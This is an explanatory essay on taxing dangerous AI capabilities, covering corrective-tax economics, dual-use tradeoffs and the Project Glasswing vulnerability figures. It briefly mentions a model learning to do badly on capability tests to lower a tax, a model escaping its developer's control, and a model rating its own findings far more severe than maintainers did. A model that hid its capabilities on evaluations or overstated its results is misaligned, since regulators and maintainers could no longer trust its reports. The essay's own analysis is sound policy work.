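# Taxing Dangerous AI Capabilities: Effects on Beneficial Uses and on Capability Removal

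## What is a tax on dangerous AI capabilities, and why does dual use complicate it?

A tax on dangerous AI capabilities, or capability tax, is a charge on an AI developer that rises with its model's measured ability to do specified dangerous tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or assisting work on pathogens. It is a corrective tax, like carbon and tobacco taxes. None of the surveys and bills discussed below, the latest from early November 2026, contains a capability tax, so the arguments for and against it rest on economic theory and related proposals.

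Dual use complicates such a tax because the tax falls on both harmful and beneficial uses of the same skill. For example, the skill that lets an intruder find a security flaw in a hospital's network also lets the hospital's staff find it first.

### External harm and the corrective tax

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou described a gap between what an activity costs the people doing it and what it costs society as a whole. Factory smoke is the usual example, and The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) uses it to introduce the AI debate. The factory owner pays for coal, wages and machines, while the neighbours pay for the extra laundry and doctor's visits the smoke causes. Economists call the neighbours' share an externality, or external harm, meaning a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price.

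In its simplest form, a corrective (or Pigouvian) tax equals the external harm of producing one more unit, so the owner faces the full cost of the decision. Suppose a factory earns $50 from its last tonne of goods, while the smoke from making it does $80 of damage to others. The factory makes the tonne if it is untaxed, but a tax of $80 per tonne would turn the $50 gain into a $30 loss, so it would stop.

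Now suppose a $20 filter would remove the smoke. The tonne is then worth making, because $30 is left over after paying for the filter. But the owner will fit the filter only if the tax is on smoke. If the tax is on tonnes, the filter saves the owner nothing, and a tonne that was worth making goes unmade. Much of the argument about capability taxes is about a version of this problem, because a model's skill is more like the tonne, which has value, than the smoke, which only does harm.

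*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, counts both cyber misuse and catastrophic risk as externalities. Faivre and Cen argue that when a firm releases a model that makes attacks easier, the victims bear most of the cost through direct losses, legal burdens, and the insurance and security work that follow. Catastrophic risk, such as the use of AI to develop a biological weapon, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The developer keeps the gains from being at the frontier, while everyone, including people not yet born, bears the small chance of disaster.

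The right tax rate is hard to set because it equals the harm that one more unit of the taxed thing causes, and nobody knows that number for a skill that criminals have not yet used. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government price severe AI risks in advance, as it has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This could help estimate the harm from an attack, but a tax authority would also need to estimate how much each extra point of skill raises the chance of one, and that second estimate would probably be less reliable.

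### What the tax measures

A simple capability tax has one rate for each dangerous skill. The developer's bill is the rate times the model's measured level, summed over the skills:

T = r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + … + rₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is the model's score on a test of skill i, and rᵢ is the charge per point. In an invented example, a legislature taxes two skills, each measured by a 100-point test. It charges $1 million per point for finding exploitable software flaws and $4 million per point for pathogen work, because it thinks each point of pathogen skill exposes the public to a larger expected loss. The tax on a model that scores 60 on the software test and 20 on the pathogen test is 60 × $1 million + 20 × $4 million = $140 million.

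The argument for this base over training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) is that compute is only a rough measure of danger. Calero (2026) points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and that the harm from a unit of compute differs between a startup and a frontier laboratory. Faivre and Cen also call thresholds of model size or training compute brittle, since firms can restructure to stay just below them.

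However, inspectors can count compute because it is a physical quantity, unlike skill. Brian Slesinsky, whose idea for an AI tax Zvi Mowshowitz criticized in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post from the time of GPT-4, thought researchers would probably never agree on a single measure of machine intelligence. A capability tax avoids part of this objection because it needs only a test for each named skill, not an overall scale. But measuring skill is still a problem, because the developer trains the model being tested and has a financial interest in its score. Faivre and Cen raise the same worry about tax breaks for models that do well on safety benchmarks, since a firm may satisfy the formal test without much reducing the underlying risk.

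The formula also treats harm as rising linearly with the score. The step from 10 to 11 adds as much tax as the step from 80 to 81, although a model that scores 40 might be useless to an attacker while one that scores 60 gives decisive help. A legislature could make the rate rise with the score, but it would need to know where the dangerous region begins.

### Possession, deployment and use

The same formula can fall due at three different moments, and the choice changes what the developer has a reason to do.

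A possession tax falls due once a capable model exists, even if the company never gives outsiders access. The reason to tax this early is that thieves could steal an unreleased model, or its developer could lose control of it. A deployment tax falls due when the company makes the model available to others. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, release is the last point at which the government can be sure of collecting tax from the developer, because nobody can reliably measure how much others use the model on their own computers. A use tax charges for each query or each token (the fragment of text by which AI companies meter their service).

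The best point to tax depends on where the harm arises. Faivre and Cen favour charging close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers can switch to less harmful alternatives. They favour charging the producer when harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, and they give unrestricted access to frontier models without safeguards as an example. This suggests taxing possession or deployment for the worst dangers. Calero reaches a similar view of flat token taxes, arguing that catastrophic misuse comes mostly from more capable models rather than from wider deployment.

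Mowshowitz made a sharper objection to taxing use. If every call to a model carries the same extra charge, customers will want each call to accomplish more, so the most powerful model available becomes the best buy, and training such models was what worried him. He preferred a tax on training runs that grows faster than their size. His objection is weaker against a use tax built on the formula above, which would charge more per call for a more dangerous model, but it still applies fully to general ability that no test covers.

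Possession taxes also have a problem that a commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained by comparison with cars. A thousand drivers do a thousand times the damage of one, so each can pay the same tax. But the first company to train a model at a new capability level imposes a large risk on the world, and the next company to reach that level imposes a smaller one. A flat charge per model would therefore undercharge the first company and overcharge the later ones. The comment concerned existential risk from advancing the frontier. For ordinary cybercrime, the later companies may matter much more, particularly if one of them sells cheaply or checks its customers less carefully.

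### Why dual use complicates the tax

In trade law "dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military applications. In discussions of AI it more often describes a capability that serves both harmful and beneficial ends, whoever the user is, and that is the sense that matters for the tax. Three pairs cover most of what people have in mind:

- Finding flaws in software. The maintainer of a program wants to know where it breaks in order to patch it, and the intruder wants the same information in order to exploit it.
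- Knowledge of pathogens. How a virus spreads, or how it evades immunity, matters to people who design vaccines and other countermeasures. It would matter to someone building a weapon as well.
- Molecular design. A system that predicts what a molecule does in the body helps chemists look for drugs and discard poisons, and a malicious user could go looking for the poisons.

The score in the formula does not depend on who is using the model, just as the tax in the factory example depends only on tonnes. Under a possession tax, a developer whose filter blocks nearly every criminal and still serves every hospital owes as much as a developer that serves both without screening.

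A further complication is that beneficial uses often have externalities too, in the form of benefits to outsiders. Faivre and Cen note that Pigou's analysis covered such benefits, including the spread of knowledge. A volunteer who uses a model to fix a flaw in a widely used piece of free software protects millions of people, none of whom pay the volunteer or the model's developer. Economists would call that protection an external benefit, and the model's price doesn't reflect it, just as it doesn't reflect the harm. Without intervention, the market may supply too much of the attacker's use and too little of the defender's. A tax on the shared skill reduces both. The dual-use penalty is the beneficial use lost because a charge falls on a skill rather than on its harmful use. Its size depends on which kind of user gives up more readily when the price rises.

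The tax could still be justified if the harm is large enough to outweigh the loss of some good uses, just as a country might accept less industrial output to get rid of smoke. But a capability tax can be set at exactly the right rate for the harm and still leave people less safe than before.

### What a taxed developer can do

Faivre and Cen describe three general responses to a corrective tax: a firm can do less of the taxed thing, substitute something else, or pass the cost to its customers. They also discuss ways around a tax elsewhere in the survey. Including those, the developer in the example has about six options for dealing with its $140 million bill, and it can combine them.

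A taxed firm can pay, and one with large revenues may treat the charge as a cost of doing business and carry on. Faivre and Cen worry that paying may even come to feel like permission. The firm can also raise prices, which under a use tax reduces what it owes because customers buy less. The tax is supposed to work this way in the textbook case, but here some of the customers who leave are using the capability to patch software.

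The developer can remove the capability, so that the model cannot do the task, either by leaving the skill untrained or by altering the trained model. Or it can withhold the capability by limiting who may use it, for instance to vetted laboratories, while the model keeps the skill. Whether withholding lowers the tax depends on the taxable event. Under a possession tax, it saves nothing. Under a deployment tax, it saves whatever the law lets the developer deduct for skills that customers cannot reach. Under a use tax, it saves the charge on every use it prevents.

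A firm can conceal the capability. Cutting the pathogen score from 20 to 5 saves $60 million at the rates above, whether the model has lost the knowledge or has merely learned to do badly on the test. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that a tax may lead firms to put their effort into tax planning and restructuring instead of reducing harm. A firm can also move training, intellectual property or reported profits to a country that charges less. A tax on domestic customers' use is harder to escape in this way because the customers stay where they are.

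For each skill, a developer that cares only about profit will keep lowering the score as long as removing the next point costs less than the rate rᵢ. That cost includes retraining and lost sales, but not the benefits lost to people who never paid for the model, such as the users of the volunteer's patched software. It also doesn't reflect whether the public is any safer. The tax is meant to reduce hazard, the expected harm that a capability makes possible, given who can use it and what they could use instead. The score is a stand-in for hazard, and if an attacker switches to a free model of equal skill, the hazard stays the same however far the taxed developer's score has fallen.

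### How far proposals have got

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts proposals into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, and automation, and reforms of the general tax system. None of the 34 is a tax on what a model can do. The August brief *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) has a category for taxes on AI's external harms, but it consists of taxes on replacing workers, on tokens and on energy.

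The token tax comes closest to a charge on use, and by September it had reached Congress. The bill that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* would levy an excise on tokens to fund housing, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads. It is meant to address unemployment, and it would tax tokens used to write a poem the same way as tokens used to write malware. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different totals on different models.

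Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess or windfall profits to address the dangers of large dual-use models. They concede that such taxes do not separate good uses from bad or charge for each additional unit of a particular harm. A profits tax gives a developer no special reason to remove a dangerous skill. This spares people who use the skill for defense, but it also gives up most of the tax's corrective purpose.

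Calero proposes a "capability-gated" tax on deployment, with higher rates for more powerful systems. But the tax is aimed at job displacement. He tentatively assumes that the most powerful systems are the most likely to replace workers rather than help them, and would drop the gating if the evidence went the other way. He also names two large weaknesses, which a tax on dangerous skills would share. It is hard to tell which systems are the most capable, and open-weight models limit the rate, since above some level customers will run a free model themselves.

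For catastrophic risk, he prefers a cap on the compute that companies spend on research, with a progressive tax just below that cap and a separate cap on single training runs. He relies on a standard economic argument that a price works well when harm rises smoothly, but a limit on quantity is safer when harm jumps at some threshold. If he is right, the same policy instrument may not suit every dangerous skill. Cyber break-ins range from minor to severe, so a price on cyber skill is at least plausible, whereas a model that gives a novice a usable weapon looks more like a threshold.

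Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* proposes the scheme closest in purpose to a tax on dangerous capabilities. The scheme would give tax credits for safety research and impose escalating penalties on firms that fail to comply. Because the penalties are for non-compliance, a developer that follows the rules would owe nothing extra for a capable model.

Lawmakers targeting dangerous capabilities have mostly proposed powers to block a model, which is closer to licensing than to taxation. The House FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The AI company Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*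 (2026) on 5 November. It would require testing and outside evaluation, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model, but only if the danger is foreseeable, imminent and very large, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A model just short of that threshold could stay on the market, and its developer would owe nothing for its dangerous capabilities.

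## When does a tax on a shared skill deter good uses more than bad ones?

A tax on each use of a model deters good uses more than bad ones when beneficial users are more likely than misusers to stop using the model as its price rises. Whether the tax is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each deterred misuse would have done and how much benefit each deterred good use would have brought. Economists have had a formula for weighing that harm against that benefit since the 1970s.

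### The best single rate

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked what to charge for a congested facility, such as a road, when users cause different amounts of harm but all pay the same price. A tax office charging for AI use has the same problem, since it can't readily tell attackers from other users.

Suppose a use costs p to provide and sells for p plus a tax of t. People keep using the model until one more use is worth only what they pay for it, so the last use is worth p + t to whoever makes it. Now raise the tax by a small step, and let sᵢ stand for the number of uses that group i gives up. On each of those uses the user loses a benefit worth p + t, the developer saves p, and outsiders escape the external harm eᵢ, which is negative for a group whose uses help outsiders. The net gain is eᵢ − t per use. Adding up over all the groups gives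 the effect of the step on society:

s₁(e₁ − t) + s₂(e₂ − t) + … + sₙ(eₙ − t)

While this sum is positive, a higher tax is an improvement. Once it turns negative, the tax is too high. The best tax makes it zero:

t* = (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

So the best tax equals the average external harm per use, weighting each group by how many uses it gives up when the price rises rather than by its total uses. A group that doesn't respond to the price gets no weight, however much harm it does.

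Here is an invented cybersecurity model that costs $5 a use:

| Group | Uses before the tax | Uses given up per $1 of tax | External harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 100 | 40 | −$2 |
| Ordinary users | 360 | 55 | $0 |
| Attackers | 40 | 5 | $30 |

The numerator is 40 × (−2) + 55 × 0 + 5 × 30 = 70. The denominator is 100, so the best tax is $0.70 per use.

Suppose attackers give up only one use per dollar of tax instead of five. The numerator becomes −80 + 30 = −50, the denominator becomes 96, and the best tax is about −$0.52, which means the government should subsidize use of the model. Each use by an attacker does as much harm as before, but attackers now respond much less to the price, so a tax mostly deters defenders. The sign changes when attackers give up about 2.7 uses per dollar, because the harm prevented then equals the $80 of protection lost when defenders use the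 model less.

A tax set at the unweighted average harm can leave outsiders worse off. The 500 uses do $1,000 of net harm, or $2 each. If the tax is $2 and the attackers are the stubborn kind, defenders drop 80 uses that were worth $160 to outsiders, while attackers drop two uses that would have done $60 of harm. Outsiders end up $100 worse off.

The $2 tax does more harm than good overall, even when attackers are more responsive to it. Attackers drop ten uses, and outsiders end up $140 better off. But users of all kinds give up a total of 200 uses, which were worth on average $1 more to them than the $5 each one cost, so users lose $200.

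### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the price before tax equals the cost of providing a use, and that the developer passes the whole tax on to customers. It assumes that the government hands the revenue back in a way that doesn't affect how much anyone uses the model. It also assumes that each group does a constant amount of harm per use, that its use depends only on the price, and that a dollar of benefit counts the same whoever gets it. The example further assumes that each extra dollar of tax reduces a group's use by the same amount until that use reaches zero.

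"Whoever" includes the attackers. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT teaching notes on Diamond's model, adds up the utility of every user, including extortionists. Many people would rather leave an extortionist's gains out. His last use is worth what he pays for it, so leaving out that benefit has the same effect as adding the price he pays to the $30 of harm. With the responsive attackers, this raises the best tax from $0.70 to $1. With the stubborn ones, the best tax rises only from −$0.52 to −$0.47. The extortionist may have earned a lot from his earlier uses, but the tax doesn't stop those, so they don't affect the calculation.

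The assumption that price equals cost makes more difference. If the developer has enough market power to charge $6 for a use that costs $5, the $1 markup already discourages use as a tax would. The best tax then falls by the size of the markup, from $0.70 to −$0.30, which is a subsidy. Developers have to recover the cost of training, so prices above the cost of a single use are likely to be common in this industry.

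In cybersecurity, the weakest assumption may be that each group responds only to the price, because attackers do better when defenders do less. Diamond found that his simple rule generally fails when users also respond to one another. In his congestion model, the price should be lower if the people who cause the most congestion respond weakly to the price and strongly to congestion.

Struyven analyzes a case with two drivers, one who responds to the toll and one who responds mostly to traffic. A toll keeps the first driver at home, and the emptier road then attracts the second. The best toll in this case is zero, even though each driver is a nuisance to the other.

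Something similar could happen with software flaws. Suppose that for every 20 uses defenders give up, enough software goes unpatched to tempt attackers into one extra use. A $1 tax still directly deters five attacker uses, but the loss of 40 defender uses leads to two extra attacker uses. Attacker uses therefore fall by only three, and the best tax falls from $0.70 to about $0.10.

A single rate is also a poor substitute for charging people according to what they do. *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Green and Sheshinski, 1976) starts from the known result that a full solution generally needs different tax rates for different people. In the example, that would mean a $2 subsidy on each defender's use, no tax on ordinary users and a $30 tax on attackers, who would all leave. By the accounting above, society would gain about $1,120, compared with $24.50 under the best single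 rate.

When a tax office can't charge people different rates, as is often the case, Green and Sheshinski show that taxing or subsidising related goods is sometimes better than taxing the harmful good directly. For a cyber model, the related good might be the engineering time needed to turn a discovered flaw into a patch. Defenders buy a lot of this time and attackers buy none, so subsidising it helps only defenders.

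### Who gives up first?

A petrol tax charges every driver the same amount per gallon, although old cars may pollute far more than new ones. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) used odometer readings and exhaust tests from California's smog checks to measure how driving changed with fuel prices between 1998 and 2008. When fuel cost per mile rose 10 percent, owners of the quarter of vehicles that emitted the most nitrogen oxides drove about 2.9 percent less, while owners of the cleanest quarter drove, if anything, slightly more.

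These responses strengthen the case for the tax, because the driving it discourages is dirtier than average. In 1998 the average harm was 61.2 cents a gallon, but the best single tax was 86 cents. Knittel and Sandler point out that a subsidy could be the best policy if owners of clean cars were very sensitive to price and owners of dirty cars drove more as petrol became more expensive.

Even with the responses in its favour, the best single tax still left about 70 percent of the deadweight loss over the whole period. This loss is the value society loses because drivers don't pay for their pollution. In the published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), the best tax removes less than a third of the loss.

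A minority of very dirty vehicles pull the average up, so a tax equal to the average harm overcharges more than 72 percent of vehicles and still charges the dirtiest too little. Varying the rate by county helped only slightly, but varying it by vehicle age cut the remaining loss to about 34 percent, because age is easy to check and correlates with pollution.

A tax on AI use would probably do worse. Harm from AI is likely to be more concentrated than harm from cars, because the great majority of queries hurt nobody. A defender's query can also prevent the harm an attacker's query would have caused, whereas driving a clean car doesn't reduce the pollution from a dirty one. And attackers have no obvious visible trait, comparable to a car's age, that separates them from other users and is hard to fake.

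There is little evidence on how AI customers respond to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run price elasticities just above one, so a 10 percent price rise would cut use by a little more than 10 percent. They call the estimates preliminary. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, describes demand as inelastic overall. But customers differ widely. Hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines mostly use cheaper models, while companies with critical tasks pay high prices.

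If that pattern carries over to security work, the dual-use penalty would fall mostly on volunteers and small organisations. A bank's security team would keep working despite the tax, but a volunteer who patches free software seems much more like the hobbyist.

A tax's effect on attackers has to be inferred from what they stand to gain. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words from GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time. A tax that raised this price a hundredfold would bring the cost of a 750-word letter to 20 cents. That could make fraud unprofitable for someone who sends a million letters and earns a few cents on each, but it wouldn't deter someone who spends a week preparing a single letter to a company's finance director.

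A tax on use should deter cheap, high-volume misuse the most. It should have the least effect on carefully planned attacks with a large payoff, which people most want to stop. Someone with a political or religious motive might not consider the cost at all, and someone using a stolen account doesn't pay the tax.

The formula uses the fall in attacks, which can be far smaller than the fall in taxed use because attackers can switch to another model. If attackers give up five uses of the taxed model but make four of them on a free one, outsiders are spared the harm of only one. In the example, the best tax is then a subsidy of about $0.50, similar to the result when attackers barely respond to the tax.

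Defenders can also switch to a free model, and a maintainer who uses one to find the same flaw protects the same people. If everyone could switch easily to an equally good model, the tax would do little harm and little good. The tax would deter defenders more than attackers if the free model were good enough for attackers but not for defenders. This seems plausible, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender would like to find all of them.

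### A fixed charge per model

Unlike the per-use taxes discussed so far, a possession tax does not increase with each query, so the price that earned the developer the most before the tax still does afterwards. The tax matters only when the developer decides whether to keep the model, or the taxed skill, at all.

If a levy of $50 million applied to any model above a certain score, the developer of a general-purpose product that earns $5 billion a year would pay 1 percent of that revenue and continue as before. People who use the product for defense would keep their access at the old price, which is an advantage over a tax on use, but attackers would also keep theirs at that price.

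A specialised model for designing vaccines might sell 40,000 design runs a year at $500 each, for a revenue of $20 million. That wouldn't cover the $50 million levy even if the model cost nothing to run, so its developer would close it and all of its good uses would be lost. The levy comes to $1,250 a run. The large product might sell 10 billion queries at 50 cents each, and the same levy would then come to half a cent a query.

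Neither figure has much to do with harm. The vaccine model may have a few hundred customers, all known to the developer by name, while the large product has millions of users the developer doesn't know. A fixed charge removes the models that earn the least, regardless of how dangerous they are or how much they benefit the public.

Within the large product, the developer can compare each skill's profit with the tax it adds. If pathogen work brings in $3 million of profit and adds $10 million to the tax bill, the developer has a reason to remove it, as long as removal costs less than the $7 million difference. If finding software flaws brings in $200 million of profit and adds $40 million to the bill, the developer keeps it. The levy therefore gives the developer a reason to remove the less profitable skill, which may or may not be the more hazardous one.

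A legislature could make the levy proportional to revenue. At 1 percent, the levy would still be $50 million for the large product and would be $200,000 for the vaccine model, which its developer could probably afford. But a charge that grows with sales is close to a tax on use, so all the earlier questions about who would stop first apply again.

Dangerous uses can also require very little computing power. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for poisons instead of avoiding them. It ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which were predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the program from public data and software.

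Under a tax based on dangerous skill, a laboratory that uses a tool like this to keep poisons out of medicines would owe a large sum, while someone who rebuilt the tool in secret would pay nothing. Anderljung and Hazell reasonably reply that restrictions are still worth having if they reduce the number of people able to do harm, even when a determined person can get around them. But making poison takes more than a list of molecules, and they think screening orders to chemical synthesis companies probably matters more than anything done to the model.

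### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Diamond's formula gives a tax rate. Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff is the broader question of whether a restriction on AI prevents enough misuse to justify the loss of good uses. They answer it by multiplying two ratios.

The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the good uses, including effects on outsiders:

Value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm per misuse / average value per use)

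The targetedness ratio compares how hard the restriction falls on each:

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected / share of good uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

(Their prose defines targetedness the other way up, with the loss of good use on top. The equation is the version that fits their argument, in which a higher number makes a stronger case for the restriction.)

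When the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm a restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys. For example, if misuse does twice as much harm as good use does good, a restriction that cuts both by 10 percent has a product of 2 × 1 = 2 and is worth having. If it cuts misuse by 10 percent and good use by 30 percent, the product is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, and the restriction is not worth having.

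A tax on use does badly on the first part of targetedness because it affects every paying user, reaching 100 percent of both misuses and good uses, a ratio of 1. Even a weak filter can do better. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, a ratio of almost 3, and they thought even this might not be targeted enough. The tax's targetedness therefore depends on the second part, the size of the effect on each group, which is determined by who responds more to the price.

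Applying these terms to the cyber example gives the same answer. If we count only effects on outsiders, the attackers' 40 uses do $1,200 of harm and the defenders' 100 uses do $200 of good, so the value ratio is 6. A $1 tax cuts attackers' use by 12.5 percent and defenders' use by 40 percent, so targetedness is about 0.31. The product is about 1.9, so outsiders gain. With stubborn attackers, targetedness falls to about 0.06 and the product to about 0.4, so outsiders lose. Including users' own benefits would lower the product in both cases.

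A score above 1 means only that the restriction is better than doing nothing. A restriction of a different size, or a more targeted one, might be better still. The estimates behind the ratios could also be badly wrong for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Restrictions can also have side effects that hurt or help good uses. Anderljung and Hazell worry that if academics lose access to frontier models, society will understand those models less well. They also cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in blocking it. Spam filters make email more useful, so cutting misuse can increase good use. A tax that priced out bulk fraud might have some of the same effect, if fraudsters had no cheaper alternative.

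### When the harm is catastrophic

The main reply in favour of the tax is that some misuse is so bad that preventing it justifies losing a great deal of good use. Anderljung and Hazell make this case for restrictions on capabilities in general, which they think are justified when defences at later stages don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and a targeted intervention is available. For a tool such as DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove the clothes from photographs of people, they give no weight to the lost use.

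The cyber example supports the reply up to a point. A tax of $8 per use drives out every attacker, but it also drives out everyone else, so it amounts to a ban. The model was worth about $1,460 to its users beyond what they paid. Closing it prevents $1,200 of harm from attacks and costs outsiders $200 of protection, which leaves society about $460 worse off. If each attack does $60 of harm instead of $30, closing the model leaves society about $740 better off despite the loss of every good use, provided that the attackers don't have another model to use.

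For a more realistic catastrophe, imagine a biology model whose good uses are worth $500 million a year. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A tax drives away 30 percent of the good uses, which costs $150 million a year. If it also cuts the chance of an epidemic by a fifth, it prevents $200 million of expected harm a year and is worth having. But if the people most likely to try are well funded or can use another model, the chance might fall by only 2 percent, and the tax would then prevent only $20 million of expected harm a year for the same $150 million.

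Supporters of the tax could answer that the epidemic might cost $10 trillion. A 2 percent cut in the chance of it would then be worth $200 million, which would again justify the tax. When the potential harm is this large, deterring even a small share of attacks can justify a large loss of beneficial uses, but if the tax deters no attacks, it can't be justified however large the harm.

This answer overlooks that some of the lost good work would have made the epidemic less severe. Suppose that losing 30 percent of the good uses delays vaccines and treatments enough to make any epidemic 3 percent more costly. If the tax also makes an epidemic 2 percent less likely, the expected harm rises by about 1 percent. This is true whether the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, $10 trillion or any other amount, because a bigger epidemic makes vaccines proportionally more valuable. The size of the catastrophe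 can settle the question only when the good uses are unrelated to it, such as cosmetics research or homework. When the good uses are defences against the same danger, the answer depends on whether the tax weakens the attackers more than the defenders.

Another argument for delay doesn't depend on criminals responding to prices. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a powerful new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. They find that adoption should be gradual. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is eventually a reason to adopt more slowly, because the damage grows too and a short delay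 gives up little by comparison.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax can delay adoption by the right amount, but the rate generally has to differ between sectors. The right rate for a sector depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be unable to stop using the technology, and how much of the damage would fall on people outside the firm. A single rate slows adoption everywhere without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Firms that would suffer least from a disaster still adopt first, even if they would do the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media company that profits from AI-written disinformation while the harm falls on democracy. A single rate can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that endanger others most also have the most to lose themselves.

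Where that isn't so, they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology for a set time and letting the others use it, perhaps with a tax as well. This suits biology better than cybersecurity, where the dangerous sector is harder to identify. Their model also has no sector whose use of the technology protects the others, so it doesn't account for patches or vaccines lost to a delay. They note that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

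## How much beneficial work depends on the taxed skills, and what have restrictions cost it?

Software security already relies on the skills a capability tax would target, although people fix far fewer flaws than AI models find. The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, and from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in 2025. The evidence on medicine and biodefense is less direct. The most useful study of how restrictions have hindered work there examines laws on handling pathogens, which Congress passed long before researchers had capable AI models.

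### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The company considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, but gave access to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could search their software for flaws before attackers had equally good tools. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

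Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that the first partners, numbering about 50, found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

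The Mozilla comparison is the most useful of these for judging a capability tax, because such a tax applies to the step from one level of skill to the next. It isn't a clean experiment, since the code changed between versions, Mozilla may have looked harder the second time, and the numbers come from the company that sells the model. But these factors alone probably don't explain a tenfold gap.

Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The models list possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Some findings go to maintainers without this check, usually at the maintainers' request. Anthropic (2026) tallies the results on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures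 to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws on the models' list | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Most of the 37,966 candidate flaws are still unconfirmed. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers through this process. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

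The next limit is how quickly maintainers can patch bugs. In May, several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. By then they had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs they had received, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet sent.

Part of the shortfall is due to delay, since software companies conventionally allow 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and many of the November reports were probably recent. But more than five months after the first tally, maintainers had patched at most about one in eight reported flaws, as far as outsiders could tell.

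### Disputes about the Glasswing numbers

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck thinks even that is generous. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one. His earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months, the dashboard added 208 fixes while the ledger added 15.

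The ledger is probably the less complete of the two. Garrity himself traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish such a record when they release a fix. Still, Anthropic should be able to give a single count of the patches if it wants credit for them.

His other criticisms are more about the value of the work. Among findings that maintainers also rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, published 34 reports he had received from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. curl is one heavily inspected project, so its record may be worse than most, but it is hard to reconcile with a 94 percent confirmation rate.

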